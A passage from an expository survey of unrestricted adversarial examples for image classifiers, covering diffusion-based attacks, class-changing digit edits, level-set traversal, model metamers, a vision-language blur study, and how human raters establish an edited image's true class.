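Here p_f is the attacked classifier's probability for the target class, and the gradient ∇ gives the pixel changes that raise the logarithm of p_f fastest. The factor σ_t² is the variance of the random noise at that step, and s_a controls the strength of the adjustment. Huang and Tang set s_a to 0.3 and apply the adjustment only during a chosen number of final steps.

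**3. Restore parts of a reference photograph, if there is one.** A saliency map m marks the regions that matter most for class y. The program adds the appropriate amount of noise to the photograph and blends it into the picture, mostly in those regions:

x_{t−1} = (1 − m) x̃_{t−1} + m x_{t−1}^ref

**4. Improving the starting noise.** Once the picture is finished, the program adds noise to it again, adjusts the result to favour y_tar, and repeats the whole process from that starting point. Huang and Tang used three rounds.

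Steps 1 and 3 are supposed to preserve the class, but both have weaknesses. The saliency map comes from the classifier under attack. If that classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, the map will protect the water and leave the boat open to change. Step 2 adapts a technique that Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021 to make diffusion models generate images of a chosen class, so the same kind of gradient can help to draw y_tar as well as cause a misclassification.

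Huang and Tang tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the success rate against the classifier that supplied the gradients and the average success rate against nine other classifiers given the same images.

| Attacked classifier | Success against it | Average success against nine others |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 51.2% |
| VGG19 | 100.0% | 50.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.4% | 49.8% |
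| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 57.3% |

No human raters checked the class of these images. Huang and Tang's formal definition doesn't use an oracle either. An image counts if the generator produced it for class y and the classifier predicts y_tar. By contrast, Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as one on which the classifier and the oracle disagree.

The comparison of eight methods used four image-quality scores instead of human raters. Three of the scores compare an image with its original, using pixel differences, local structure, or features from another neural network. The fourth compares the statistics of two collections of images. ScoreAdv did best on all four. But none of the scores measures which class people see, which is the first condition in SCOOTER's definition. A small change in the right place can alter that class without lowering a similarity score much.

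Huang and Tang also tried a defence that adds noise to an attacked image, then removes the noise with another diffusion model. This usually erases fine adversarial patterns, but it lowered ScoreAdv's success rate by only 18.7 percentage points. They suggest that alternating between denoising and adversarial changes makes the images more robust. The drop would also be small if some images had acquired features of the target class, because removing noise would leave those features in place.

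### Text prompts and previews

Other recent methods keep the basic loop and change how it describes the class or applies the push. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. The intended class is a word in the prompt. Their method averages the current push with earlier ones, so that its direction changes less abruptly:

v_t = βv_{t+1} + (1 − β)g_t

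Here g_t is the classifier's gradient at the current step, v_{t+1} is the average from the previous step, and β is 0.5. A switch turns the push off once the classifier predicts the target class and turns it back on if further denoising undoes the change. After two failed attempts, the push stays on.

These two additions greatly improved the images and barely changed the success rate. The score that compares whole collections of images (lower is better) fell from 36.11 to 14.49, while success against ResNet-50 rose from 98.80% to 99.18%. Much of the damage in the simpler version apparently came from continuing to push the image after the prediction had already changed.

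The 99.18% figure relies on the prompt as evidence of each picture's true class. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues first discarded labels that caused trouble for Stable Diffusion, such as the ambiguous "drake" and "black widow", leaving 466 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. ResNet-50 still assigned 28% of the pictures generated without an attack to a class other than the prompted one. It may have been wrong about some of these pictures, while others may not have shown the prompted class. An attack that starts from such a picture can appear successful without causing a new error.

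Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to rival methods. They inspected the images and found that two of these methods, SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser, produced invalid images nearly half the time, though they do not describe a formal human study. They argue that such images inflate success rates against other classifiers. If an image prompted as a dog no longer shows a dog, any competent classifier will label it as something else, and the attack will seem to transfer well. They therefore trust only the success rate against the original target. But the same image also counts as a success against that target, so that rate is reliable only if someone checks that the images still show the prompted class.

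A classifier trained on finished photographs may give unreliable gradients for a picture that is still mostly noise. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore use one to four large denoising steps to make a rough preview of the finished image at each step of generation. Their program calculates the adversarial change from the preview and applies it to the current noisy picture.

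The prompt describes the intended class, and an ℓ2 limit keeps the attacked image close to the one the model would otherwise have produced. The program also ends its adjustments to a step early when the preview suggests the attack will probably succeed.

The preview also lets Hu and colleagues avoid searching through the entire generation process. Such a search makes it hard to tell whether a weakness lies in the classifier or the generator. The generator is also a neural network, and the search may find starting noise that makes the generator ignore the prompt. If a prompt for a cat produces a dog and the classifier labels it a dog, the generator has failed and the classifier is correct. Hu and colleagues link this problem to SD-NAE images that did not match their prompts.

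### When a stronger push draws the other class

All these attacks favour images that the classifier assigns to another class, and real pictures of that class are among them. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, express the problem as a product of two probability distributions:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x | y_tar) · p_dis(x | x_orig)

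The first factor, the "victim distribution", is high for images that the attacked classifier assigns to the target class. The second, the "distance distribution", is high for images that resemble the original. An attack searches for images that make both factors high. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped distance distribution around the original pixels. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a generative model fitted to the single original image, which allows large pixel changes if the result still looks like a natural variation of the original.

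For MNIST, they fitted this model to shifted, rotated and warped copies of each digit. Whoever chooses these transformations also decides which changes count as preserving the class. A 6 is still a 6 after a slight rotation, but half a turn makes it a 9.

They also generated images from the victim distribution alone. The images were vague shapes when the victim was an ordinary digit classifier, but clear digits of the target class when it was adversarially trained. Addepalli and colleagues similarly observed that large attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to add features of another class. Since the easiest way to make a robust classifier predict "8" may be to turn the image into an actual 8, it is even more important than with a weak classifier to have people check that a successful attack kept the true class.

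Zhang and colleagues ran such a check on 1,800 adversarial digits, and five annotators recognised the original digit in 92.6% of cases. The figure partly reflects their choice to adjust every method beforehand so that about 90% of its images would keep their class. When they instead adjusted the methods so that most images barely fooled the classifier, two of the older attacks turned most 1s into the target digit. The digit 1 also caused the most trouble for Song and colleagues' generator.

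On ImageNet, they varied c, a number that multiplies the push at every denoising step, much like s_a in ScoreAdv. Annotators saw each altered photograph beside its original and had to pick the altered one, so an accuracy of 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

| Strength of push (c) | Success against attacked classifier | Average success against other and defended classifiers | People identified the altered image |
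|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.5% | 51.6% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 88.4% | 55.9% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 91.3% | 59.6% | 74.6% |

A stronger push fooled more classifiers and made the changes easier to notice. However, a visible change does not always change the class, and the annotators did not say what the photographs showed. So some of the extra successes at c = 20 may be sensitivity errors, and in others the picture may have started to show something else.

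## How edits that change the class and keep the prediction are made

A program can detect a sensitivity error by checking whether the classifier's answer has changed. To produce an invariance error, it must keep the answer fixed and also detect when people would assign the picture to a new class. A program that could always do this would already be a perfect classifier. Attackers therefore usually approximate human judgment with a second classifier or a real picture of another class, and sometimes have a person edit the picture by hand.

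The search is much simpler when a formula gives the true class. In one test problem, each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, and its class is the sphere it lies on. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues studied a classifier that computes a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of its 500 coordinates. It is right on nearly all ordinary points, because the ten ignored coordinates usually add little to the distance. To cause an invariance error, an attacker takes a point on the inner sphere and increases the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The computed distance stays the same, so the classifier still predicts "inner".

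The ignored coordinates also allow a sensitivity error. An attacker can start with a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates the classifier uses, and enlarge the ten it ignores, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier's answer changes to "inner". Each kind of attack works from only one of the spheres, so a researcher who tried only one kind would find no weakness on the other sphere.

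It is also fairly easy to find edits that some image classifiers ignore. A digit classifier may begin by turning every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is below or above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes faint noise but also faint strokes that people can see. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after this step, so the classifier must give both the same label.

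### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues wanted an attack that requires no knowledge of a classifier's weaknesses, so their program makes small edits that should change the digit people see, without using the classifiers it is meant to fool. The researchers then check which classifiers' predictions stay the same. Because every classifier is tested on the same edited images, one set of human labels is enough.

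One version of the attack tries to change as few pixels as possible (the ℓ0 norm). Suppose it starts with an 8.

1. The program collects the training images of all the other digits, leaving out the least typical 20%.
2. It makes altered copies of each one, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. People should still see the same digit in each copy.
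3. It picks the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which in this case is a 3.
4. It marks the pixels whose values differ by more than half the full range, and sorts them into clusters with a standard grouping method called spectral clustering.
5. It applies every possible combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidate images.
6. A generative model trained on digits scores how plausible each candidate is as an example of a given digit, which saves people from inspecting them all.

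The alignment in step 2 matters because a 3 drawn slightly to one side would differ from the 8 in many pixels unrelated to its shape. Choosing among the clusters removes more unnecessary changes, halving the number of changed pixels on average. In the example, turning the 8 into a 3 required only one of the three clusters. One candidate lacked the right changes and failed, while another became a 3 but had extra pixels at the bottom. Successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

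The ℓ∞ version is simpler because every pixel may change by up to ε, so the program doesn't have to choose between clusters. The researchers specified target digits that tended to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1. The program then moved each pixel as far towards the aligned target as the limit allowed. At ε = 0.3, a black background pixel can become dark grey and a white stroke can fade to light grey, so traces of both digits may remain.

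Both versions are slow because alignment takes minutes per image. They also need a dataset in which comparing images pixel by pixel is meaningful, such as MNIST, where the digits are centred on a plain background. Pixel comparison is less useful for photographs, since two photographs of geese can differ in almost every pixel.

Tramèr and colleagues also made edits by hand. They built an image editor that enforced the norm bound, and one of the researchers used it to alter 50 randomly chosen test digits until each seemed to show something else.

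### How people labelled the edited digits

Forty raters each labelled 100 images of digits, 50 of them unmodified. All the raters agreed on 98 of the study's 100 unmodified images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of raters gave the edited image the same new label.

| Edit | Class changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
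| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At ε = 0.4, a person could change the class of most digits, so the program's 37% was low more because its automatic search was weak than because the limit was safe. At ε = 0.3, the person did only slightly better than the program. That limit seems to protect most digits, although a more skilled editor might have changed more of them.

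The 55% figure may be slightly too high for the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues report that raters agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 ℓ0 edits, agreed on the original for 34 and reached no consensus on 18, which totals 107. In their 2019 account of the same experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18 in the text, which total 100, but 55% in a table. For the ℓ∞ edits, they give 21% in the table but only 14 class changes in 100 in the text. The tables may include edits for which a new digit was the most common label but fell short of 70%.

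### How classifiers labelled them

Tramèr and colleagues tested the classifiers on the automatic edits for which the raters' most common label was a new digit. A classifier that detected the change would give the same label. The table shows how often six classifiers did so, each of which labelled 99% of unmodified digits correctly.

| Classifier | ℓ0 edits | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
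| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks edits outside the limits the defence was designed for. ℓ0 Sparse defends against changes to a few pixels. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") compares an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning each pixel black or white.

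On the ℓ0 edits, the three defences meant to handle such changes matched the raters' labels 38% to 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the undefended network. Ordinary robustness tests can also be misleading. Against standard attacks at ε = 0.4, Binary-ABS gave the original label 60% of the time, which counts as a good result, but on edits of the same size that had changed the digit, it gave the raters' label only 8% of the time.

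Agreement was generally lower at ε = 0.3 than at 0.4, even though the smaller limit changed fewer digits. When two edits both change the class people see, the smaller one is the stronger attack because it is less likely to change a classifier's prediction. The columns also contain different images, because each includes only the edits that changed the raters' most common label.

The gap between defended and undefended classifiers is less certain than it looks in the table. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network's labels matched the raters' on only 54% of the ℓ0 edits, slightly below ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network. The later paper reports 80% for its undefended network, a ResNet-18, and the same figures as the 2019 paper for the five defended classifiers. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on which undefended network is used for comparison.

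In a separate test, Tramèr and colleagues used a classifier with a certified defence. For 87% of the MNIST test digits, a proof guarantees that this classifier will return the correct label under any edit within ε = 0.4. They gave it all 100 automatic edits at that limit, including those that had not changed the digit. It returned the original label for 96% of them, and its labels matched the raters' for 63%. On the 50 edits made by hand, its labels matched the raters' only 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

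Those results are close to what a classifier would score if it always repeated its answer for the original image. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones, so that classifier would score 63% and 12%. The proof correctly guarantees that the classifier's answer will stay the same, but that answer is wrong for images where the edit changed the digit.

### Using a second classifier as the judge

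Tang and colleagues replaced the human editor with a second classifier. Their system is a supervised variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into latent variables z, a decoder that rebuilds the image from them, and a classifier f₂ that reads the class directly from z. To turn a 4 into a 5, the attack starts from the encoded 4 and adjusts z to reduce this sum:

J = −log f₂(y′ | z) + k · J₁ + α(1 − D(z)) + γ‖z‖

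- The first term falls as f₂ becomes more confident in the new class, y′, here a 5.
- J₁ is the attacked classifier's loss for the old class. It falls as that classifier becomes more confident that the rebuilt picture shows a 4.
- D is a further network that checks whether z resembles the encoding of a real image. Outside that region, f₂ could be confident about a meaningless picture.
- The last term keeps z near the centre of the latent space, where the decoder has had the most practice.

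The weights α and γ are fixed, but k starts at zero so that the program first works on turning the picture into a 5. The attacked classifier's confidence in "4" drops during this stage. Once that classifier's loss passes a set target, k rises and the program searches for a version of the 5 that the classifier again labels "4". In Tang and colleagues' example, the attacked classifier ended up 99.41% confident that the 5 was a 4.

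The judge, f₂, misclassified 1.36% of ordinary digits, compared with 2.73% for the classifier it helped to attack. But f₂ is also a neural network and can have systematic errors of its own. If it classifies a distorted 4 as a 5, the program will report an invariance error even though people still see a 4.

Tang and colleagues attacked FaceNet, a system that converts each face into a list of numbers and treats two faces as the same person if their lists are close enough. Their program edited 1,000 celebrity portraits to change the apparent gender while keeping FaceNet's match. Thirty annotators judged whether each result was still a face and whether its gender had changed. On average, 69.8% of the attacks kept the match and were judged to show a face whose gender had changed.

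The annotators' judgement of gender served as evidence that the edited picture showed a different person. This is reasonable for large changes to a face, but the same person can look more masculine or feminine in different photographs. Asking the annotators whether the two pictures showed the same person would have been more direct, because that is FaceNet's task.

The resulting images also passed a detector designed for ordinary adversarial examples. The detector simplifies an image by smoothing it and reducing its shades to black and white, then rejects the image if the prediction changes too much. At one setting, it rejected 10.2% of unmodified digits and between 77.6% and 98.0% of the images from four standard attacks. It rejected Tang and colleagues' digits about as often as unmodified ones. Smoothing can remove the fine pattern that a standard attack adds, but not the real strokes that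 make up the 5 in their example.

Tang and colleagues describe a simpler version that needs no second classifier. It moves the latent variables at least a set distance from their starting point while keeping the attacked classifier's answer the same. The distance replaces the oracle, but it is a poor substitute because a long move may produce either a new digit or the same digit in very different handwriting. If the digit is the same, the classifier is right to keep its answer.

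### Borrowing another picture's scores

A classifier's answer depends only on its final scores, so another approach is to find a picture of something else with the same scores. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues produced pictures whose scores matched exactly, using a network that can run backwards. Most networks discard information as they process an image, but this one converts the image into an equally long list of numbers, from which it can rebuild the image perfectly. It uses a few of these numbers, z_s, as class scores and ignores the rest, z_n, when it classifies.

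The attack takes z_s from one image and z_n from another, joins them, and runs the network in reverse:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n)

The new picture x* has exactly the same scores as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it looks like the second image. The scores therefore leave out information that matters about the class, and the ignored numbers determined almost everything that people could see in x*.

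To measure how much information the network ignored on MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on z_n alone. It misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network using z_s. The discarded numbers therefore contained enough information to identify nearly every digit. Standard training did not push the network to use that information, because the scores were already accurate on ordinary images.

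The reversible network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as the 28.7% and 30.4% of two common designs. The researchers also attacked a standard network, ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards. They started with a picture of one class and adjusted its pixels over 3,000 steps until the network's 1,000 scores for it nearly matched those for a picture from another class. The result still looked like the starting picture.

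If this second procedure starts with an image of a dog and matches the network's scores for an image of a goose, the result is an invariance error relative to the goose but an ordinary sensitivity error relative to the dog. We therefore cannot conclude from the resulting image alone that the network ignores the features that distinguish a dog from a goose.

### Walking from one photograph to another

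A stronger test would track the classifier's answer throughout the change from goose to dog. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called level-set traversal. A level set is the set of all images to which a classifier gives the same confidence for a particular class, much as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height.

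The method needs a source photograph, such as a goose, and a target photograph, such as a Scottish terrier. From the current image x, it repeats these steps:

1. Calculate Δ, the pixel changes that would turn x into the target.
2. Calculate g, the direction in which pixel changes most quickly raise the classifier's loss for "goose".
3. Remove from Δ the part that lies along g, and move a small way in the remaining direction:

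   x ← x + η(Δ − (g · Δ / ‖g‖²) g)

4. Make a further tiny adjustment that raises the confidence in "goose", to correct for the curvature of the contour.
5. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its value for the original photograph.

Step 3 works because confidence barely changes when an image moves at right angles to g. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and each step rules out only one direction among them, so nearly all of Δ remains. With η at 0.01, the program takes up to 400 steps to get close to the terrier. After ten steps, a typical number for an ordinary attack, the image is still visibly different from the target.

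Balasubramanian and colleagues tried about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five random targets each. They tested normal and adversarially trained versions of two network designs, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. The table gives the confidence in the source class for the original photograph, then the average confidence over a linear blend from that photograph to the final image. The last column is a neural network's estimate of how different the final image looks from the target.

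| Network | Confidence, original | Confidence, along the blend | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.219 |

For the normal ResNet-50, the final image is almost a copy of the target photograph. The largest difference in any colour value averages 0.046 of the full range, or about 12 steps out of 255. People would surely see a terrier, although the comparison relies on image metrics, not human labels. For the adversarially trained networks, traces of the source photograph sometimes remain, especially with DeiT-S. Human raters would be more useful for those images because their true class is less obvious.

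An ordinary attack that started with the terrier and aimed for "goose" could produce an almost identical final image, but the two methods take different routes to it. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended 1,000 pairs of images, each with an ordinary adversarial image and a real photograph of the class it imitated. The normal ResNet-50 was confident at both ends of the blend, but its confidence typically fell to nearly zero in between. Its confidence stayed close to 1 along the blends from level-set traversal. The network's region for "goose" therefore extends continuously from real geese to pictures that look like terriers, and it extends in the same way to photographs of many other classes.

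Images in the middle of such a blend are harder to interpret because they resemble double exposures, in which people might see a goose, a terrier, both or neither. The same problem affects another measurement, in which Balasubramanian and colleagues blended the source with two final images at once. Average confidence in the source class was 0.83 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the normal one. They interpret this difference as a sign that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to real changes. That may be true, but some of these blends still show the source object and others are probably invalid images, so not all of the extra confidence is mistaken.

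A goose photograph and a terrier photograph are usually very far apart in pixels, so these results fall outside the definition used by Tramèr and colleagues, which limits the distance between images. Level-set traversal shows how much an image can change while the classifier's prediction stays the same. In the MNIST attack, the prediction stays the same after a small edit that changes the true class.

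### Metamers and images that lose their class

These methods start with a real photograph of another class, which almost guarantees that the result will show something recognisable. A search without that starting point often ends in noise. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same internal activity in a network as a reference image. The term comes from colour vision research, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people.

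In 2023, Feather and colleagues made metamers for more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people could still recognise some metamers that matched a network's early layers. Those that matched deeper layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable than any other method tried, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

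An unrecognisable metamer of a dog is an invalid image, like Borji's coloured noise, and not an invariance error. It shows that the network's internal activity for "dog" can occur without anything people would call a dog, but not whether the network would still predict "dog" after an edit turned a dog into a cat.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for very different images that still activate the same part of a network. They began with a reference image that strongly activated one of the network's class units, such as the unit for "cup". A generative model then produced new images from lists of 4,096 numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm selected the lists whose images best combined a large difference from the reference, measured at a chosen stage of the network, with little change in the unit's activity.

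Moving away from the reference in pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast, while moving away in the middle and deep layers mainly altered texture and pose. Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to identify the images from 12 choices. Overall, people recognised images made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more easily than those made with a normal one. But when the search used deeper layers, the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the normal network's became easier, so the adversarially trained network lost much of its advantage.

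This study had a program generate new images, instead of replacing the object in a photograph or removing part of it, and tested whether people still saw the original class. The network's stability was correct if they did, but otherwise the image might show another class or nothing at all. Keeping one unit active also doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same. In a test on 77 units of the adversarially trained network, the search reduced their activity by 34% on average, which could let another class become the prediction.

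### Vision-language models and missing evidence

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can also fail to respond to changes in an image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested six of them by blurring the part of the picture that a question was about. One program located the relevant object and another traced its outline. When they found no clear object, Zhang blurred the whole picture.

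Zhang compared each model's probabilities for the next word of its answer before and after blurring the relevant region of the image. On three sets of questions about the contents of images, the probabilities barely changed in 40% to 97% of the examples, depending on the model and the question set. In a test of one model on 200 examples, they barely changed in 41.5% of the examples when only the relevant region was blurred, compared with 6% when the whole image was blurred.

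Information about the blur was usually present inside the models. Zhang took 83 examples on which one model had barely responded to the blur, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image-processing component. The classifiers told blurred from unblurred pictures 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of the same examples. The information seems to get lost or go unused between the image-processing component and the written answer. However, detecting a blur is easier than identifying the blurred object, so the test does not prove that the component's output contained everything needed to answer the question.

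Zhang's experiment removed evidence without substituting a different object. If a cup is blurred, "yes" may still be the correct answer to whether the picture contains a cup, because people can often recognise a blurred object from its outline or surroundings. If they cannot, the question no longer has a clear answer. An invariance error occurs when the correct answer changes but the model's answer does not, for example if an editor replaces the cup with a vase and the model still answers "yes".

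Insensitivity to the blur was also an unreliable sign of mistakes. On questions about whether an object was present, one model was wrong on 10.5% of the examples where the blur affected its output least and on none of the examples where the blur affected its output most. On questions about basic visual details, the pattern reversed, and the same model was wrong on 15% of the least affected examples and 25% of the most affected.

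## Establishing the true class of an edited image

Researchers have to measure the true class of an edited image. The label they give the same image can change depending on who looks at it, how long those people look, which answers they can choose from, and how researchers combine their answers into one label.

Early checks were simple. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a test in which 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, viewed original and altered MNIST digits. The participants still recognised the great majority of the altered digits. Later studies had to handle photographs, more classes, and edits strong enough to make people disagree about the class.

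### Which answers to offer

The most open format shows one picture and offers every class in the task, plus an answer such as "none of these" or "cannot tell". Borji designed a study of this kind for heavily altered images. Without that last option, someone who sees only coloured noise must still choose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and a random choice will match the original class one time in ten. Borji's design also never shows a participant the same photograph at two edit strengths, because anyone who had seen the clearer version would know what to look for in the noisier one.

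Few people could choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are particular breeds or species. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used nine broad classes instead, such as dog, bird and insect. People can choose among these, but their answers don't show changes within a class, such as an edit that turns a beagle into a poodle.

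A yes-or-no question avoids the long list by naming the intended class, for example "Does this picture show a ladybird?" But people who know what to look for may accept a red blob that they would not have called a ladybird unprompted. A "no" could mean that the picture shows another class or nothing recognisable, so researchers can't tell a class-changing edit from an invalid image, or judge whether the classifier's new answer is right. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) named the class but added a middle answer, "partly class", for cases such as an object with the size and shape of a ladybird but no black dots.

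Some studies ask people to choose between just two classes, often the original one and the one a classifier predicted. This is quick, but it forces a choice even when neither label fits, and the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. Someone who sees an orange blur and has to choose between "basketball" and "refrigerator" will probably pick "basketball" even if they can't make out a ball.

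Researchers have disagreed over how well people can predict the labels machines give to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could do so reliably for many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, and to the limited choice of answers. When the experimenters controlled for the answers offered, the choice of images and other design details, agreement fell to near chance.

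An "unsure" button removes some of these guesses, but cautious people press it more often than confident ones, and researchers must decide how to count the unsure answers. Suppose 50 of 100 answers name the original class, 20 name another class and 30 are "unsure". The original class has 50% support if researchers include the unsure answers in the total and 71% if they discard them.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), participants had to choose between two class names, each with three buttons for "certain", "hesitating" and "guessing". The buttons record how sure people are of their choice, but someone who sees a third class cannot report it.

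### Turning votes into a label

Suppose 60% of all possible raters would give an edited image its original class and the remaining 40% would all give it one other class. If researchers pick raters at random and each rater answers independently, the result depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | Original class | Other class | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60% | 40% | – |
| Two raters who must agree | 36% | 16% | 48% |
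| Two raters, disagreements dropped | 69% | 31% | – |
| Majority of three | 64.8% | 35.2% | – |
| Majority of five | 68.3% | 31.7% | – |
| At least seven of ten | 38.2% | 5.5% | 56.3% |

If two raters independently label an edited image, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the original class and a 40% chance of choosing one other class, both choose the original 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both choose the other 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). They disagree the remaining 48% of the time. If researchers drop the disagreements, the original class accounts for 36 of the remaining 52 cases, or 69%. In a set made up entirely of such images, this would raise the label preservation rate from 60% to 69% without any change in how people see the images. Dropping the disagreements would also remove many images near a class boundary, where the edit's effect is most in doubt.

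Using more raters doesn't remove the ambiguity. With several hundred raters, a majority vote would almost always give the original class, which is the most common answer, but it would hide the 40% who disagree. Requiring 70% agreement, as Tramèr and colleagues did for digits, would almost always leave the image without a label.

Careless answers can look like real disagreement, so most studies include pictures with an obvious answer to catch inattentive raters. The number of raters excluded varies widely. Reznik and colleagues removed 4 of 64, while Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, removed 154 of 400.

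Even attentive people disagree about difficult pictures. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images by searching for pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, then collected ten human judgements on each. An individual's answer matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so a classifier that always gave the majority answer would disagree with about one person in seven.

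The same study found that the four classifiers used to make the images matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers used for each image always chose opposite labels, so exactly one of them agreed with each participant. The informative finding is that none of the four matched people much more often than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These matched participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

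### Looking unmodified and keeping the class

In many human studies of unrestricted adversarial examples, participants judge whether a picture looks real rather than what it shows. The largest is SCOOTER, in which Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks change colours: SemAdv (Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift) and the newer cAdv and NCF, which recolour separate regions. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP (by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik), use diffusion models.

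The attacks edited ImageNet photographs to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each participant passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, then rated 50 genuine photographs and 50 successful adversarial images from one attack. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model that accepts pictures, rate the images on the same scale. The last column below shows how often GPT-4o gave an adversarial image a negative rating.

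| Attack | Success against classifier | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, genuine | GPT-4o detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

None of the attacks was imperceptible. An attack counted as imperceptible only if its images' average rating was within 0.2 of the average for genuine photographs, and even AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, had a difference of 1.11. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the difference is no more than 0.2. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because a study with very few raters might miss a large difference, and researchers could mistake that failure for proof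 that the images look real.

GPT-4o worked as a rough screen for four of the six attacks and gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the genuine photographs, but it missed most AdvPP images and more than a third of the ACA images. Screening a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with roughly £215 for a human study. A researcher could use GPT-4o to reject an obviously visible attack, but its positive ratings are weak evidence that people would notice nothing.

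Automatic image-quality scores did worse. A combined ranking from eight such scores put NCF first, although people found its changes the most obvious.

The ratings also depended on which pictures people saw together. Unmodified photographs scored between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but only 0.59 when shown with AdvPP images and 0.72 when shown with ACA images. When the edits were harder to spot, people apparently became suspicious of the unmodified photographs too.

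SCOOTER's definition has separate conditions for looking unmodified and keeping the class, but the study tests only whether images look unmodified. Participants never had to name the object in a picture. This matters for ACA, which Fazlija and colleagues say produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. ACA's realism ratings can't show how many of these images kept the original class.

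### Checking the class with an object detector

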